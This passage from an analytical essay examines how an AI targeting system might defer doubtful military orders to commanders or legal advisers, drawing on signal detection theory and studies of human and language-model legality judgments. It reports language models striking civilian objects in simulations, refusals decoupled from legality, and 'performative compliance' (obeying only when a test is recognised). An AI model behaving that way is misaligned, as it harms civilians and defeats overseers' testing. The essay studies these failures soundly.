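A deferral should make a well-informed adviser quicker to object, whereas the clinicians became less likely to act when a patient really had the condition. If carrying out an unlawful order is ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, an adviser who reviews all orders should object when the evidence is at least 4.9 times as likely to come from an unlawful order as from a lawful one. For deferred orders, the figure is 1.2. This assumes that the adviser's evidence is separate from the machine's, since otherwise the same suspicion would count twice.

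A better message for an adviser might be that the system has reached no conclusion about this order, and that about one in 13 of the orders it refers turns out to be unlawful. Neither experiment tested such a message, and the force would need a reliable estimate of that proportion.

### When unlawful orders are rare

Telling advisers how often deferred orders are unlawful might also help with the low-prevalence effect, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and about 40% when only 2% did, although the weapons were the same.

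*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that making targets rarer usually reduces false alarms as well as hits. People seem to demand more evidence before they report a target, and they give up sooner when they don't see one.

For a system that refers orders, this means that an adviser's H depends on the mix of orders she receives. Suppose a force tests her on orders of which half are unlawful, and measures H = 0.8 and F = 0.1. In service, unlawful orders are rare, and her H drops to 0.6. If her d′ is unchanged, F drops to about 0.03. The deferral band should then run from 2.2% to 17.5%, but the machine still uses the old limits of 2.5% and 27.6%. It therefore refers an order that is 25% likely to be unlawful, because it calculates an expected loss of 0.68 for referring and 0.75 for refusing, but the true expected loss for referring is 1.12.

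Deferral can make this problem smaller or larger. With the illustrative costs, deferral reduces it, because 7.5% of the orders the adviser sees are unlawful instead of 2%. But if carrying out an unlawful order is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the machine refuses any order with more than a 0.4% chance of being unlawful, so fewer than one in 250 of the orders she sees is unlawful. Unlawful orders would then be rarest among those she reviews when missing one does the most harm.

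People can be very bad at spotting rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that how often each kind of target appears matters, not just how often targets appear overall. An adviser who regularly sees unlawful orders about detainees might still miss a rare one about protected cultural property.

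All this evidence comes from visual searches. A lawyer reads an order and has more time, but might still stop checking early after a hundred routine orders. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Cox contrasts the low-prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people who see fewer examples of something start to count borderline cases as examples. An adviser affected in that way would object to lawful orders more often.

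A force could at least test its advisers with the mix of orders they will receive. It could also slip in test orders it knows are unlawful and promptly tell the advisers whether they caught them. This kind of feedback has reduced the effect in laboratory searches, although the benefit seems mostly limited to the kinds of target people practised on.

### Confident mistakes

Deferral can also make the machine's remaining decisions less reliable for some kinds of case while making them more reliable on average. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested selective prediction on five image and text datasets. Withholding more answers raised average accuracy but tended to widen the gaps between groups, and accuracy fell in some groups.

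This happens when a model has learned a misleading shortcut. Suppose a machine has learned that orders citing a legal review are lawful, because nearly all of those in its training data were. Most orders are ordinary, and it judges 90% of them correctly. On unlawful orders that cite a review, it is right only 40% of the time. Now let it withhold its least confident answers. If its confidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the results might be:

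| | Ordinary orders | Unlawful orders that cite a review |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it answers everything | 90% | 40% |
| Share it still answers after withholding | 62% | 33% |
| Accuracy on those | 98% | 32% |

In the second group, the model's mistakes are mostly confident ones, so withholding the unsure answers removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for many symmetric confidence distributions, including the bell curve, withholding unsure answers improves accuracy in groups where the model is right more than half the time and worsens it where the model is right less than half the time.

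The system may still improve overall. In this example, the machine's own mistakes on the second group fall from 60 in 100 to 23, and the reviewer will catch errors in some of the orders it hands over. The danger is that people will trust an order more because the machine did not refer it. A commander who assumes the machine refers every order it is likely to get wrong would be right about ordinary orders but badly wrong about the others.

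Jones and colleagues found that when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups, withholding answers improved accuracy in every group. This training requires the designer to know which groups to look for, so a shortcut that nobody had noticed would remain.

### "Friend" or no answer

Some combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid shooting their own side, already require soldiers to interpret a similar lack of an answer. In one design, a unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means the target is a friend. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, and the soldier has to decide without the device's help.

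The chance that a target that doesn't reply is an enemy depends on who is nearby. Suppose a fifth of friendly transponders fail and there are no civilians. If half of 100 possible targets are friends, 60 will not reply, and 50 of those (83%) are enemies. If 90 of the 100 are friends, 28 will not reply, and only ten of those (36%) are enemies. A soldier who learned in the first situation to shoot when there is no reply would mostly shoot friends in the second.

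Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian military research on how people use such aids, including experiments by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. The researchers calculated the best threshold for shooting given the aid's reliability and compared it with the threshold participants used. Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability, and their trust in it was poorly matched to its accuracy. Participants who were told the true reliability relied on the aid about as much as they should have. In a later experiment, people were better at telling friends from enemies when the display included a symbol that faded as the aid's reliability fell.

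In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), 12 military police soldiers shot at targets in a live-fire test, using rifles with a target identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they fired at, but had no significant effect on how many threats they missed.

Identification aids do help when they work. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 people guarded a checkpoint in a computer simulation. With either a rifle-mounted light that turned blue for friends or a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots, they shot more enemies and fewer friends than they did without help. But the light never failed, and every target was either a friend or an enemy, so the absence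 of a blue light always meant an enemy. The experiment did not test how people respond when a missing light is ambiguous, as it would be for soldiers in the field.

In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith made the dots on the map lag ten seconds behind the friends' real positions. People shot significantly more friends, while still shooting over 90% of enemies. They apparently took a missing dot as evidence that the target was hostile. Telling them about the delay made no difference, but they always completed the block without the warning first, so habit may have played a part. The participants were defence research staff and students, not soldiers.

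A late map is bad advice rather than deferral, but it shows how readily people draw conclusions from a missing signal. The same could happen with a system that refers doubtful orders. If no referral normally means that the system found no problem, and the system loses its connection and checks nothing for an hour, soldiers could not tell an unchecked order from one that had passed. The system should therefore mark each order it has checked, so that soldiers can recognize an unchecked order by its missing mark.

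## How reliably officers, lawyers and language models judge legality

To set a deferral band, a designer must know how often the reviewer recognises unlawful orders (H) and how often she objects to lawful ones (F). The figures used so far, such as H = 0.8 and F = 0.1, are invented, and no published study seems to have measured either rate for legal advisers reviewing orders. The closest evidence comes from surveys and experiments in which soldiers, officers, lawyers and scholars judged hypothetical orders and attacks.

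### Clearly unlawful orders

In June 2025, the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty US troops, and the researchers described the results in Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). Of the troops, 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) counts the other 80% as understanding their duty to disobey some orders. When asked to describe an unlawful order, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

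Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would disobey a specific order. The share depended on whether the order was to torture prisoners, to kill civilians by shooting or starvation, or to attack a city with a nuclear weapon. Their answers also depended on what they had read beforehand. Of the troops who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had just answered questions about the duty to disobey. A reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

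If refusing counts as recognising, H for the nuclear order was 31% without the earlier questions and 44% with them. These figures probably understate how well troops recognise such an order, since a soldier may know it is unlawful and obey anyway. A legal adviser only has to say the order is unlawful, so she should do better. The figures may also overstate how many troops would refuse in practice. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who directs the lab, calls what troops would do "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*.

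The published results don't cover lawful orders, so they give no false alarm rate, and a soldier who refused every order would get a perfect score. The reminders may therefore have made troops better at telling lawful orders from unlawful ones, or just more willing to refuse. Similarly, starting a referral by asking an adviser whether an order was manifestly unlawful might raise her H, her F or both.

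### How many civilian deaths are too many

It is easy to judge that bombing a city full of civilians is illegal, but harder to judge whether an attack on a lawful target would kill too many people nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but it sets no numerical threshold for what counts as excessive.

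*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested the reliability of people's judgments about how many civilian deaths would be legitimate in war. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 scholars of the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 US and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens each answered questions about two wartime scenarios. The researchers checked whether experts gave similar answers (convergence), whether answers changed with facts that ought to matter (sensitivity), and whether answers stayed the same despite irrelevant influences (robustness).

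Unlike the ordinary citizens, the scholars and officers did well on sensitivity. But neither the scholars nor the officers reached what the researchers considered reasonable convergence. A group can easily do well on sensitivity and badly on convergence. Suppose three experts would accept 3, 10 and 50 civilian deaths for destroying an enemy headquarters, and each would accept half as many for destroying a supply depot. All three understand the rule and respond to the facts. Yet if an attack on the headquarters were expected to kill 20 civilians, two of them would judge it unlawful and the third would judge it lawful.

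Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers, and the institute also reports large differences between American and non-American academics. These were answers to a questionnaire, so they are poor evidence of how either army behaves in war. But they suggest that two allied headquarters with the same facts and the same treaty might disagree about whether an order is lawful.

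Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the institute that they had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, but that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

### Politics and the facts of the case

Some of the disagreement among lawyers appears to be political. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports a 2013 experiment in which 331 Israeli legal experts each read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportionate. The versions combined four descriptions of the goal with four descriptions of the risk to human rights. Each row of the table adds one change to the version in the row above.

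| Change to the plan | Change in the share who judged it proportionate |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | |
| Prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 points |
| The attack to be prevented is severe | −1.2 |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 |
| **Risk** | |
| Capturing the targets is not feasible | +13.6 |
| Their car is outside the city | +23.7 |
| They are on a motorcycle instead of in a car | +1.9 |

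Only the changes of 20.0 and 23.7 points were clearly statistically significant. The experts responded to whether a strike was preventive and whether bystanders were at risk. They hardly responded to how severe the prevented attack would have been, which is odd because severity is supposed to be a large part of judging proportionality. The researchers suspect that the wording or the sample size may explain this.

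The experts also placed themselves on a scale from hawk to dove. After adjusting for the facts of the plan and for age, sex and religiosity, the researchers estimated that 90.9% of hawks would judge an average plan proportionate, compared with 78.1% of centrists and 52.1% of doves. The experiment can't show whether the average plan was in fact proportionate, but if it was, nearly half the doves were wrong, and if it wasn't, more than nine in ten hawks were.

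This gap looks like a difference in threshold rather than skill, because changing the facts moved hawks and doves by similar amounts. On the bell curve used in signal detection theory, objecting to 9% of plans instead of 48% corresponds to a threshold about 1.3 standard deviations higher. Suppose the reviewer with H = 0.8 and F = 0.1 has a colleague with the same d′ and a threshold that much higher. The colleague would catch only 33% of unlawful orders and object to 0.5% of lawful ones. With the illustrative costs used throughout, the deferral band would run from 2.5% to 27.6% for the first reviewer and from 3.2% to 11.6% for the second. The machine would therefore refer an order with a 20% chance of being unlawful if the first reviewer were on duty, but refuse it outright if the second were.

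These numbers have limitations. Half of the experts were master's students who already had law degrees, and the rest worked in the public and private sectors, so few may have specialised in the law of war. Researchers can't assign political views at random, so something else associated with being a hawk might explain the difference. The researchers think that hypothetical cases probably exaggerate the influence of ideology and understate that of the facts. Targeted killing was also an unusually divisive subject in Israel. However, the boat strikes are also unusually divisive in the United States, and orders that divide a country are among those a machine would most need help with.

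### Judging an attack by how it turned out

A designer might look for the true answers in the findings of courts and military investigations, which have more time and evidence than an adviser and also know what happened next. In September 2009, an American jet called in by German forces bombed two stolen fuel trucks stuck on a river bank near Kunduz, Afghanistan. Up to 142 people died, most of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. German prosecutors cleared the officers who had called in the strike, because the officers had not known that civilians were there. The law judges a commander only on the information available at the time, as Furze (2019) explains in *How do you judge tough military decisions?*

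Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can follow that rule. They wrote three hypothetical cases, one of them based on Kunduz. All participants read the same facts about the decision, but some were then told that civilians had died and others that none had. The participants were Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without field combat experience. In all four groups, people were more likely to call the attack unlawful if told it had killed civilians. The Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias, and the Australian officers also showed comparatively little. Broude and Levy conclude that operational experience may protect people against this bias better than legal expertise does.

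The bias would add errors to the training data that no machine could learn to predict. Suppose commanders order 100 strikes on identical information, and 30 of them happen to kill civilians. If investigators found 60% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70 unlawful, there would be 32 unlawful strikes in their records, although nothing known beforehand distinguished those from the other 68. An adviser who had approved all 100 would appear to have missed 32 unlawful orders, and the machine would learn to defer to her less often than it should.

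Investigators may also give too little weight to the military advantage a commander expected. Opinio Juris' *So How Do We Assess Proportionality?* (2015) accepts this criticism of judging commanders afterwards, but disputes other objections to surveys of how laypeople understand proportionality. Test orders avoid the problem if experts label them without knowing any outcome. Hindsight might still affect advisers' real decisions, because people who expect to be judged that way tend to act more cautiously, as Inbar Levy told Furze. A more cautious adviser would probably object to more lawful orders.

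### No true answer to score against

Learning to defer needs true answers to train on. In the X-ray example, a panel of radiologists supplied them, and a biopsy or the patient's later health could in principle show whether the panel was right. No comparable check exists for proportionality, and a vote by a panel of lawyers depends on who is on the panel. If the Israeli experts' judgments were independent, a panel of three hawks would approve the average plan by majority vote about 98% of the time, and a panel of three doves about 53% of the time. A machine trained on either panel's votes would learn that panel's outlook, and an adviser who shared that outlook would score well.

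A force can still measure H and F on clear cases. Nearly every military lawyer would agree that firing on the shipwrecked is unlawful and that an order to move a supply truck is usually lawful, so reviewers' answers can be scored on test orders like these. For doubtful orders, a force can only measure how often reviewers agree.

How often two advisers disagree limits how accurate they can be on average. Suppose there is a correct answer for every order, even if nobody knows it. If the advisers disagree on a share D of the orders, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least D and their average accuracy is at most 1 − D/2. For example, if they disagree on 30% of doubtful orders, their average accuracy on doubtful orders is at most 85%.

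High agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Two lawyers bound by the same Justice Department opinion would always agree, even if the opinion was wrong. A designer who mistook their agreement for accuracy would treat both as infallible.

The deferral formula therefore lacks its main inputs for the very orders whose legality is in doubt. A machine could usefully learn to predict how a group of lawyers would divide over an order, but the formula requires the probability that the order is unlawful. If 60 in 100 lawyers would object, that probability is 60% only if the majority is right in 60% of such cases.

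### A sound process instead of one right number

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, argues that if experts can't agree on a number, the law should concentrate on the steps an army takes before deciding to attack and on how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. He thinks the purpose of proportionality is to make protecting civilians one of the attacking army's aims. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up to the convergence study, also casts doubt on whether experts can give commanders practical guidance on numbers. It turns to virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with a person's character.

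Cohen's suggestion would be useful for testing reviewers, because many questions about process have answers. For example, a reviewer can be asked whether anyone confirmed that the building was in military use, or whether the commander considered striking at night, when fewer people would be inside. An adviser who approved an attack without noticing that nobody had checked the building would have made a measurable mistake, regardless of how many deaths one thinks should be permitted.

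It is less certain that following the steps also brings people's conclusions closer together. In the Israeli experiment, the experts answered four yes-or-no questions about the plan: whether its goal was worthy, whether it would work, whether it used the least harmful practical means, and whether the benefit justified the harm. International humanitarian law traditionally requires only the last of these tests, while a 2006 Israeli Supreme Court decision requires a fuller analysis. About 76% of the experts approved the average plan on the last question alone, but only around half approved it on all four. (The paper gives 45.2% but also reports a drop of 24 points, which would make it 52%.) The longer analysis did not reduce the influence of politics, which if anything was slightly greater. Everyone answered all the questions, so the experiment can't show how lawyers would decide if they had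 used only one method.

Speed can also make a process look better than it is. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, discuss a Pentagon report that an AI assistant called AskSage cut the time needed to validate information about civilians near a target by 97% during an Army exercise. They point out that nobody has independently verified this and that saving time is not the same as protecting civilians better.

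### Pressure on the lawyers

An adviser's error rates also depend on what happens to advisers who object. In February 2025 the Trump administration removed the top lawyers of the US military services. During the 2026 war with Iran, according to Shoker and Dorsey, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the JAG Corps, the military's uniformed lawyers. They quote him calling safety and legal practices "operational risks". The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce civilian harm, shrank from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year.

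No study has compared the lawyers' advice before and after these changes. Many may be advising exactly as they did before, and federal law still protects the independence of the top lawyers' advice. But a lawyer who fears for her job may demand stronger evidence before she objects, which would lower her H even if she knew the law just as well. If that has happened, a system trained on pre-2025 records would overrate its reviewers and refer orders to them that it should refuse.

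Time pressure is easier to quantify. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States says AI systems generated roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, and that its forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Checking 1,000 targets a day would take 100 hours of legal work daily at six minutes each, the reviewer's pace in the earlier queueing example. In the war in Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target. At that speed, one person could check 1,000 targets in under six hours but do little more than confirm what the screen showed.

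### Models that refuse overt requests

Researchers have tested language models in this way more often than they have tested military lawyers. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 requests that explicitly broke the law of war. They wrote the requests based on the 161 rules in the Red Cross's study of customary law. Most of the models rejected the requests, although some did so less clearly and consistently than others.

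These cases were easy because the violations were overt. Even a high hit rate doesn't show how well a model tells unlawful requests from lawful ones unless we also know its false alarm rate. A model that refused 98% of unlawful requests would have a d′ of 3.7 if it wrongly refused 5% of lawful ones, but only about 2.1 if it refused half of the lawful ones. Mavi and colleagues acknowledge the danger of over-refusal, but their 322 requests can't be used to measure it.

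They also found that a standard safety instruction at the start of the conversation improved most models' explanations of why they refused, which a legal adviser would need when an order is referred. But some models failed to refuse requests that used technical language or asked for computer code. Military orders are full of grid references, weapon designations and abbreviations, so a model judging them would constantly encounter technical language.

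Models can also choose unlawful actions without being explicitly asked to, so a model that refuses a request to bomb a civilian building may still choose to bomb one when it is an option in a plan. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for states in 90 simulated crises, choosing military actions turn by turn. All three attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average civilian harm the models accepted, on a scale built for the study, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

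### Refusing and complying in WARBENCH

The most detailed comparison is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models in January and February 2026. It used 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and weapons removed, and asked each model for a tactical decision. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields, heritage sites and power plants that serve both soldiers and civilians. For each model, the table gives the share of applicable legal constraints it mentioned, the share of opportunities in which its decision respected the law, and the share of scenarios it refused to answer.

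| Model | Constraints mentioned | Complied | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
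| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusing scenarios and complying with the law are "completely decoupled". GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but broke the law more often in those it answered. The pattern of refusals is also hard to explain as legal judgment. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence and legal problems.

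"Completely" is too strong, however. Across the nine models in the table, the correlation between refusing and complying is about 0.7, mainly because the small models rarely did either. The results do show that a refusal is weak evidence that a particular scenario posed a legal problem. The models were also free to propose a lawful plan, so declining to answer was closer to a wrongful refusal than to refusing an unlawful order. Since the compliance score covers only answered scenarios, a model could improve its score by refusing the hardest ones.

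The scoring has weaknesses too. Three military law experts turned the legal rules into checklists, which GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 applied by majority vote. All three models also took the test. The two commercial models came first and second overall, and DeepSeek came first among the large open models. They may be the best models, but judges that had not taken the test would have been more convincing. Disproportionate force was the largest category of violation, at 38% of the total, and it is the one on which human experts disagree. For those cases, the score measures agreement with one checklist. Strikes on protected sites (27%) and on civilians (19%) are firmer evidence of error.

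For a system that refers doubtful orders to a person, the share of legal constraints a model mentions may matter more than how often it complies with them. Li and colleagues found that models which mentioned more constraints also complied more, and they infer that most violations come from failing to detect a legal problem. A model that doesn't identify a building as a hospital has no reason to refer an order to bomb it. The test may slightly overstate how often models miss a problem, since a model can respect a rule without mentioning it.

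The small models are the ones that would fit on a drone or a soldier's laptop. They mentioned fewer than a third of the constraints, and sometimes authorised strikes on hospitals without any sign of recognising their protected status. When the researchers compressed these models to run faster, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and an average decision still took 17 to 20 seconds. A drone that lost its connection would have to rely on the least reliable models just when it couldn't refer the order. Letting models reason step by step before deciding reduced violations, but it takes even longer.

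Comparable results for the models released since then do not appear to be public. Newer models would probably score higher, at least on clear cases, but those scores might not carry over to real operations. Hernandez Delgado warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) of "performative compliance", in which a model obeys the law when it recognises a test and behaves differently once oversight weakens. Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests of a model on its own reveal little about a headquarters where tired people have seconds to check thousands of its outputs. They want armed forces to test the model, the staff and the chain of command together before relying on them.

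Such a test would also have to record how confident the model was, because refusal and compliance rates don't show whether its probabilities are accurate enough to base a deferral band on.

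## Routing a doubtful order to a commander or a legal adviser

Suppose a targeting system receives an order to strike a warehouse where a militia stores rockets. The newest photograph in the target file is three years old, and this morning's drone footage shows people carrying mattresses inside. The system must estimate how likely the order is to be unlawful, decide whom to ask, write the message, decide how to handle the strike while it waits, and record the answer. The order, the reviewers' error rates and all the costs are invented.

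### Choosing between two reviewers

The system estimates p, the probability that an order is unlawful, starting from the base rate. If 2% of orders are unlawful, the odds are 2 to 98. Suppose the system has learned that an old photograph combined with signs of people sleeping in the building is three times as common among unlawful orders as among lawful ones. For an order with both features, the odds become 6 to 98, so p is about 6%.

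Two people could review the order. The commander who issued it can answer within a minute, but he recognises few unlawful orders (H = 0.3) and seldom objects to lawful ones (F = 0.02). Asking him costs 0.02. The legal adviser is the reviewer from the earlier examples, with H = 0.8, F = 0.1 and a fee of 0.1. As before, carrying out an unlawful order costs 10 and wrongly refusing a lawful one costs 1. Applying the one-reviewer formula to each person gives:

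| Option | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is | Cost at p = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10p | below 1.3% | 0.60 |
| Ask the commander | 0.04 + 6.98p | 1.3% to 3.1% | 0.46 |
| Ask the adviser | 0.2 + 1.9p | 3.1% to 27.6% | 0.31 |
| Refuse | 1 − p | above 27.6% | 0.94 |

The warehouse order goes to the adviser. The commander receives only slightly suspicious orders, for which a quick and cheap check is enough.

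In the running example of 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful, a machine with a d′ of 2 would divide the work like this:

| Who decides | Orders | Unlawful among them | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine complies | 772 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Commander | 106 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Adviser | 109 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Machine refuses | 13 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.7 |

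Interrupting the commander 106 times lowers the total loss only slightly, from about 90 when the adviser was the only reviewer to about 88.

He becomes more important when time is short. Suppose about half of the lawful targets would be gone by the time the adviser answered, which raises the cost of asking her to roughly 0.5:

| Cost of asking the adviser | Ask the commander | Ask the adviser | Refuse |
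|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 3.1% to 27.6% | above 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% to 11.0% | 11.0% to 13.8% | above 13.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.3% to 12.0% | never | above 12.0% |

At 0.5, the warehouse order goes to the commander, who would approve it seven times in ten if it were unlawful. If every order were this urgent, the adviser would see about eight orders in 1,000 instead of 109, and the force would carry out 7.3 unlawful orders instead of 5.6. The machine would also refuse more orders by itself, because blocking a suspicious order then has a lower expected loss than leaving it to a commander who usually approves.

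### The commander's conflict of interest

The issuing commander is not an independent check, because he has already decided that the order should go ahead. Withdrawing it means admitting a mistake in front of his staff. If he already knows the order is unlawful, the only thing he learns from the referral is that the system flagged it.

His H of 0.3 may therefore be too high. If it were below about 0.16 and the other figures stayed the same, the machine should never ask him and should send orders with a p above 2.5% straight to the adviser.

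A single H also averages over kinds of mistake that the commander may catch at different rates, so the reason for a doubt can matter as much as its size. Suppose half of all unlawful orders rest on a factual error, such as relying on an old photograph, and the commander catches 60% of those when the machine points out the problem. In the other half he knows the facts but has the law wrong, or doesn't care about it, and he catches none. His average is still 0.3, but the machine should ask him about factual doubts when p is between 0.7% and 7.7%, and never about legal ones. On these figures the warehouse order would go to him after all, if the only doubt was whether people now live there.

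Armed forces already look for independence when they investigate a strike. After a missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, a US official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the case needed an independent body from outside Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war. The separation was incomplete, because the head of Central Command ordered the inquiry and the findings went back to his command (Al-Monitor, 2026). A retired service member told researchers writing for Just Security that the command environment shapes what a commander considers worth investigating. The same influence could affect which referrals a commander takes seriously.

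### The adviser's lack of authority

When the order goes to the legal adviser, the calculation treats her answer as final, but the commander decides, so her objection stops the strike only if he accepts it. Suppose he accepts three-quarters of her objections, whether or not they are correct. Her effective H falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and her effective F from 0.1 to 0.075, and her band shrinks from 3.1–27.6% to 4.4–16.8%. If he accepts only half, the band shrinks to 10.7–12.2% and she is hardly worth asking, even though her legal judgement has not changed.

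The law protects the independence of military lawyers' advice but doesn't require commanders to follow that advice. Even a very senior officer's objections may not change the decision. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026) mentions reports that the head of Southern Command retired early after his objections to the boat strikes went unheeded.

The essay also quotes a more hopeful account from General John Hyten, who commanded US nuclear forces in 2017. He explained that year that if the president gave him an illegal order, he would say so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. A yes-or-no model leaves out those other options. The adviser might approve the warehouse strike on condition that a drone first watches the building for an hour, or that the attack waits until the people have left. If changes like these recovered half the value of the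 lawful orders she blocks, her band would widen slightly, to between 2.2% and 28.8%. The bigger benefit may be that a commander will accept an amended order more readily than a cancelled one.

A force could also send the adviser's objection to the issuing commander's superior. Commanders would keep authority over the order, but the one who gave it would no longer decide whether the objection was sound.

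### What the message asks

The earlier experiments on deferral messages support showing the adviser the facts before the machine's assessment. She also needs the date of each piece of information, because a three-year-old photograph can look the same as a new one.

Three specific questions are better than "Is this strike lawful?", which invites a general impression. They are whether anyone has confirmed since the photograph that the building still holds rockets, who the people with mattresses are, and whether the expected harm to them is excessive. Somebody can look up or go and find the answers to the first two, so only the third needs the kind of judgement on which experts disagree.

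The message should also state how often orders referred to its recipient turn out to be unlawful. In the example, the rate is about one in 12 for the adviser and one in 50 for the commander. A commander who reads that 49 of every 50 warnings are false may well stop reading them, which is another reason to doubt that his H would stay at 0.3.

Finally, both reviewers have to know whether the strike will go ahead if nobody replies.

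### While the order waits

Holding an order is a temporary refusal. In the example, the machine holds 215 orders, of which about 204 are lawful, so nearly all the delay falls on soldiers who did nothing wrong. The machine could instead carry out the order while it asks a commander or legal adviser, which is closer to what current guidance expects of most soldiers.

The better choice depends on how much harm each course can do before the answer arrives. The machine should hold the order if

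p × (harm done during the wait if the order is unlawful) > (1 − p) × (harm of the delay if it is lawful).

A missile does all its harm at once, so for the warehouse the left side is 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. Holding is better than firing unless the delay would destroy more than about 64% of the value of a lawful strike. For an order to detain 40 men at a checkpoint, the left side is only 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 if an hour's unlawful detention counts as 0.2, and the men may walk away if the soldiers wait. The machine should pass on that order and refer it at the same time, because someone can release the men later.

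If soldiers under mortar fire ask for a strike on the mortar, a delay or a wrongful refusal could lead to deaths on their own side. Raising the penalty for a wrongful refusal from 1 to 5 raises the threshold below which the machine simply complies from 1.3% to 3.9%. Different kinds of orders need different lists of penalties, and somebody with authority has to set those lists before the fighting starts.

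The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers in time. If it only minimized expected loss, it would comply when p is below 9.1% and refuse when p is above that, so the warehouse strike would go ahead. A commander who wanted to avoid review could exploit this rule by issuing orders shortly before their deadlines. If the rule were always to hold fire, an enemy could stop every doubtful strike by jamming the radio link. A second adviser at another headquarters would reduce both problems if the system could reach her without using the same radio. Holding fire is probably the safer default for strikes that can't be undone and don't protect troops in immediate danger.

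### Flooding the reviewers

An enemy who discovered that mattresses trigger a referral could put mattresses in every rocket store. The adviser in the earlier queueing example could decide ten cases an hour, but referring cases to her stopped being worthwhile at about 8.75 an hour. If she normally received six, three false alarms an hour would push her past that point, and the extra orders would go to the commander or stay with the machine.

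The system can rank the waiting orders by how much a review is likely to save, which is more precise than raising the referral threshold for all of them. At the ordinary fee, asking the adviser about an order with a p of 12% lowers the expected cost by 0.45 compared with the next best option. For an order with a p of 4%, the saving is only 0.04. When too many orders arrive at once, the system should send the 4% orders to the commander and keep the adviser for the others.

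Ranking fails if the decoys look as suspicious as the real cases. The force would then have to gather more evidence before referring anything, for example by watching whether the people with mattresses stay overnight. It could also give less weight to a kind of clue that had suddenly become common, but the increase might be real, because the war had reached the town and more civilians were sheltering in warehouses.

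### Recording answers and testing reviewers

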